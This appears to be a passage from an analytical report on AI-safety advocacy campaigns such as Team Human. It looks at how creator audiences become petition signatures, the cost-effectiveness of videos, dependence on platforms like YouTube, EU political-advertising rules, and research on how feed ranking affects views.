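Whether a creator's audience hears about the campaign depends on the creator making a video about it. A creator who only adds a name to the website contributes to the 300 million without necessarily telling their subscribers. The Center for AI Safety says many of the creators have made videos, which implies that some have not. Its press release named Nikole, Species and Kyle Hill. Hill has 2.83 million subscribers, about a thirtieth of Rober's total.

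### From a view to a message

Team Human needs its subscribers to watch, then click a link, sign and contact a representative. Other AI campaigns and posts give some idea of how many people reach each stage.

| Stage | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Over 300 million | Subscriptions to Team Human's creators, with overlaps |
| View | Over 150 million | Views of Jacob Coxon's resignation post within two days |
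| Like | 153,000 | Instagram likes for Pull the Plug's interruption of the Canva event |
| Signature | 340,000 | Names on Ekō's Human Statement |
| Message | Over 160,000 | Messages from more than 30,000 people through ControlAI's tools |

These figures come from different campaigns, so dividing one by another doesn't give a conversion rate. They don't include clicks because campaigns rarely publish them. Team Human put its subscriber total at the top of its page but showed no running count of signatures beside the form.

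A video with a large audience can produce few signatures. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500,000 people watch a video, 1% of them click the link, and one in five of those sign. The video produces 1,000 signatures. If all the signers live in the United States and are spread evenly, each of the 435 members of the House of Representatives has two or three of them as constituents. Giving every member 100 signers would take 43,500 signatures, or nearly 22 million views at the same rates.

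Team Human asks for a postcode so that it can send each signature to the signer's own representative. This is an improvement on Ekō's form, which doesn't ask for one. But because a single click both signs and contacts the politician, congressional staff will probably give the contact no more weight than a form email. If one in twenty of the 1,000 signers also wrote a personal letter, Congress would receive 50 letters.

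The timing of the delivery could also reduce its value. The Center for AI Safety planned to take the signatures to Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026, when many members of Congress were about to leave office. Their successors, elected in November, would not take their seats until January.

### What a minute of attention costs

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare the value of AI-safety channels in *How Cost-Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (2025). They took the total minutes watched and adjusted for the quality of the audience, how faithfully the video conveyed its message, and how well that message matched what they thought people should hear. They then divided the result by cost to get quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar. Chen has useful knowledge of the subject but also a stake in it, because he co-founded Manifund, which has raised money for people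 who make such videos.

The adjustments can change which video scores higher. Suppose a $20,000 documentary gets 500,000 views averaging eight minutes. That is four million minutes, or 200 per dollar. An interview that also costs $20,000 gets 20,000 views averaging 40 minutes, which is 40 minutes per dollar, a fifth as many. If the estimators decide that the interview's audience of researchers and civil servants matters ten times as much, a multiplier nobody has tested by measurement, the interview's score rises to 400, twice the documentary's.

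It is equally unclear which costs to count. Some creators work for little or no pay, so leaving out their time makes their videos look cheap. A sponsor also needs to know what would have happened without its money. If the creator would have made the same video anyway, the sponsorship bought no extra minutes.

Campaigns can avoid much of this expense by working with established creators. According to *This Former NASA Engineer Has 85 Million YouTube Subscribers* (Shibu, 2026), Rober's videos earned roughly what they cost to make. A campaign that persuades him to cover AI therefore gets millions of minutes of viewing without paying for production, whereas one that starts a new channel has to pay staff before it has an audience. This is a good argument for Team Human's approach, as long as the creators do make videos.

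None of these estimates measures what viewers do afterwards. ControlAI's total of messages from Americans doesn't show how many came from any particular sponsored video. A count for each video would be much more useful to a sponsor. In the earlier example, if the video with 1,000 signatures cost $20,000, each signature cost $20. The sponsor could compare that with the cost of getting a signature through email or at a public meeting.

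### Dependence for reach, money, contacts and tools

YouTube can reduce a video's audience without removing the video. YouTube (2019) announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by claiming that the earth is flat. The policy covered less than 1% of videos, which people could still find by searching. When a video's audience shrinks, most campaigners cannot easily tell whether YouTube is recommending it less or people are less interested.

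Kurzgesagt ran into this problem in 2026, when YouTube was trying to suppress "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated videos. According to Bug's *YouTubeov udar na AI slop donio kolateralne žrtve*, people who saw the channel's new video about superpredators clicked on it at the usual rate and liked it, yet it became the channel's worst performer in about ten years. After speaking to YouTube's representatives, Kurzgesagt concluded that an automated system had mistaken the video for AI slop and stopped recommending it. Bug suggests this happened because AI channels had copied Kurzgesagt's animation style so often. The channel withdrew the video and planned to release it again a few weeks later with small changes.

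A channel with 25 million subscribers can talk to YouTube's representatives and wait a few weeks, but a campaign that has to bring people to a protest on Saturday can't. Smaller channels also complained. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, and that people who narrate their own videos without showing their faces were also affected.

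Many creators also depend on YouTube for a share of advertising revenue, which it can withhold from videos it considers inauthentic. Its rules allow AI-generated videos under certain conditions (McClure, 2026, *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*). According to Bug, the penalties for breaking the rules include a 90-day suspension of earnings, and human reviewers may want recordings of the editing and narration before they restore a channel's income. Sponsorship from the Center for AI Safety can help a creator get through such a suspension, but the creator then depends on the charity's budget and priorities.

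YouTube doesn't give creators their subscribers' email addresses, so a signing form is useful partly because it collects addresses. Whoever runs the form usually keeps the contacts. The Future of Life Institute's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses and professions among the information it collects from people who sign its open letters. ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* names the organisation as the controller of its supporters' data, which in British law means it decides how and why to use the data. Ekō collects the email addresses in its own petition drive, although dozens of other organisations endorsed the same declaration. A creator who sends thousands of viewers to another group's form may be unable to contact them again without that group's help.

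Even a mailing list usually relies on somebody else's software. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Terms of Service* (2025), newsletter subscribers also agree to the terms of Substack, which provides the service. PauseAI began by gathering people on Discord. If Discord closed that server, PauseAI would lose the place where newcomers meet organisers and would need another way to reach anyone whose email address it had not kept.

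Small campaigns depend on tools even more. Resistbot's *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late* is an open letter to Congress that calls for independent safety tests and a ban on unapproved cycles of AI self-improvement. It had 1,394 signers, who could sign by text message. Whoever wrote it didn't need to build software that matches signers with members of Congress, but would probably have to start again if Resistbot closed. Losing a tool is usually less serious than losing reach or contacts, because a group with a copy of its list can move to another provider.

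### When the host is also the target

Google develops AI models and owns YouTube, Meta develops AI models and owns Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk controls both X and the AI company xAI. All three have a commercial reason to dislike videos and posts calling for a halt to AI development, and they control the systems that determine how many people see those videos and posts.

In April 2026 the children's advocacy group Fairplay and more than 200 other organisations and experts sent a letter to the heads of YouTube and Google. According to WTOP News' *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from ‘AI slop’ videos* (2026), they asked YouTube to label all AI-generated videos, ban them from YouTube Kids and stop recommending them to anyone under 18. YouTube replied that it already limited such videos in the children's app to a few high-quality channels and was working on labels. Google's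 AI investment fund had recently put $1 million into Animaj, an AI animation studio that makes videos for children.

The online video publication Tubefilter (2026) calls this a complicated position, because Google hopes to make money from tools that also fill YouTube with junk and crowd out human creators. But Google has reason to listen, since advertisers and viewers may leave if the site gets worse. It also has good reason not to suppress Rober, who could tell his 85 million subscribers about it.

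There is no public evidence that YouTube, Meta or X has suppressed content because it warned about AI risk. A bad detector most likely explains what happened to Kurzgesagt's superpredator video, which wasn't about AI risk. Most videos do poorly, including many in favour of AI, though a campaigner whose video does poorly may suspect the company of suppressing it.

Coxon's post spread very widely on X, which is some evidence against suppression there. It isn't a very good test, though, because Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Musk's rivals. A post urging people to shut down xAI would be more convincing evidence if it got the same attention.

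Companies have used their control of a platform in other political disputes. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia while parliament was considering a law that would make the company pay publishers. The block also emptied the pages of charities and health services, which Facebook said was a mistake. It restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the law. Facebook acted openly, but outsiders would find it much harder to detect a platform quietly lowering the ranking of AI campaigners.

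Researchers could test whether YouTube disfavours AI-risk videos by comparing them with videos about other dangers, matched by channel, length and the share of viewers who click. If YouTube recommended the AI videos much less often and couldn't explain why, campaigners would have grounds for complaint. Since October 2025, European Union rules have let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, which makes such a test more practical.

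### The end of political advertising in the EU

The clearest example of a change affecting campaigners across Europe came on 10 October 2025, when a new EU regulation on political advertising took full effect. It requires labels showing who paid for an advertisement and restricts the use of personal data to target it. Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political advertising in the EU before the rules applied, and Meta announced the same in July 2025. Both said the rules were unworkable or too uncertain.

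The change affected more than political parties, because the regulation defines political advertising to include paid messages designed to influence laws and regulations as well as elections. Meta also stopped taking advertisements about social issues. The ban would probably have prevented a German group from paying Meta to promote a petition for an AI treaty. An AI company could still advertise a chatbot to the same people, because ordinary product advertising continued.

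Unpaid posts were also unaffected, so campaigners could still reach existing followers and hope that others shared their message. Groups in Britain could keep buying advertisements because the country is outside the EU. Extinction Rebellion could still run its Facebook trial in Birmingham and Cardiff, but would have had trouble running the same advertisements in Paris.

Google's ban also covered paid political promotions inside YouTube videos, which could create problems for sponsored AI-risk videos. A creator can accept money to explain how a model deceives its users, but if the sponsor also pays for an appeal to support an AI law, the video may count as political advertising in the EU. Team Human can partly avoid the problem because its creators joined without payment, but it would still have to keep the separate sponsorships out of its campaign for an international agreement.

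No AI-risk group appears to have published figures showing how many sign-ups it lost. PauseAI's surge of September 2026 included protests in Paris and Berlin, so the group could grow without these advertisements, though it might have grown faster with them. Comparing groups in EU countries with groups in Britain before and after October 2025 would better measure the effect of losing the advertisements, provided the groups had previously spent similar amounts on advertising.

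Better figures exist for a different kind of withdrawal in Canada, where Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in August 2023 in a dispute over a law on payments to publishers. A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two sites and had not made it up elsewhere. The block covered unpaid posts as well as paid ones, so campaigners in the EU should have lost much less.

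### How much ranking changes people's views

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to a chronological feed or an algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and some of their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. Their party allegiance didn't change.

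Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, which the researchers suggest explains the difference. An AI campaign might benefit in the same way from a few weeks of high ranking if viewers subscribe during that time. A campaign that loses visibility while public interest is high may never reach the people who would have followed it.

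Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effects of ranking on X without the company's permission, using a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds*, 2025). Moving hostile political posts down made people feel warmer towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people feel colder by a similar amount. Other researchers could use the same method to test whether moving AI-risk posts up or down affects whether people sign a petition.

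An earlier and much larger experiment found that changing people's feeds had almost no effect on their political attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom were given chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Those given chronological feeds spent much less time on the sites, and on Facebook the amount of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Critics later noted that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the results might have been different with its usual algorithm.

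These experiments were about party politics, on which many people already had firm views. Opinions about superintelligence may be easier to change, or people may scroll past posts about it. Ranking has a clearer effect on what people see than on what they believe, and most of a campaign's potential supporters never see its material. For the video with 500,000 views, halving the recommendations could mean 500 fewer signatures even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

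### Creators paid by the industry

AI companies and their allies pay creators too. CNBC reported in February 2026 that Google and Microsoft were offering some creators several hundred thousand dollars for long partnerships promoting AI products. These are commercial deals, but a creator who depends on one has good reason to avoid criticising the company. According to WIRED, Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the pro-AI network Leading the Future, has paid influencers to spread favourable messages about American AI and warn about competition from China.

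American disclosure rules are stricter for products than for politics. The Federal Trade Commission requires creators to tell viewers when a company has paid them to endorse what it sells. The Federal Election Commission has not required influencers to add a similar notice to every paid political post. A video that attacks AI regulation without mentioning an election may also fall outside campaign finance rules.

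Concerns about hidden payments to creators extend beyond the AI industry. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Chorus, a programme for Democratic-leaning creators, had offered some of them up to $8,000 a month under contracts that restricted what they could reveal about the funding. Several participants disputed the account. Viewers who hear about such payments may also doubt creators who joined a campaign unpaid.

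Team Human has disclosed that the Center for AI Safety sponsors some videos, and labels let viewers identify them. The labels don't show how much the sponsor paid or whether it approved the script. Publishing both would help the campaign answer accusations of buying support and make it easier to demand the same from Build American AI. Some creators might refuse to reveal their fees because other sponsors would use the figures in negotiations.

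### Email lists, chapters and other platforms

An email list is much smaller than a YouTube audience, but a campaign can use it repeatedly. Suppose ControlAI emails its roughly 50,000 British subscribers, 40% open the email, and 5% of those write to their MP. That produces 1,000 messages, equal to the number of signatures from the video with half a million views. ControlAI could send another email the following month without paying a sponsorship fee, though fewer people would respond if it asked too often.

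Email also leaves campaigners more dependent on Google than they might expect, because many supporters use Gmail. Since 2024 Google has required large senders to verify their identity, offer an easy way to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. These rules are reasonable, and a group can still keep a copy of its list. But if it adds thousands of casual signers, many of them may mark its messages as spam, which makes it harder to reach everyone else.

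Posting on several sites protects a campaign against a mistake by one of them. It also takes time, since an hour-long YouTube documentary needs different editing for TikTok or Instagram, and it may reach many of the same people. It does little about the conflict of interest, because Meta, which owns Instagram, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, also develop AI models. The Canadian outlets that lost their Facebook readers could still use other sites, but they lost most of that engagement anyway.

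Local chapters are the best protection against losing an online service, because members can meet and phone each other without it, but they are expensive for the number of people they reach. PauseAI's British chapter costs about £1,000 a year for each person who will fairly reliably turn up when asked. Its annual budget could sponsor several videos with far larger audiences, but very few of those viewers would come to a meeting with an MP.

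A campaign can use creators to find people and immediately ask them for an email address and a postcode. Each extra question may put some people off. If 1,000 people would sign without giving a postcode and 900 would sign with one, the campaign loses 100 names but can match the other 900 with their representatives. Team Human asks for both, accepting that risk. The postcodes would also let it invite signers to local meetings if it had organisers nearby to run them.
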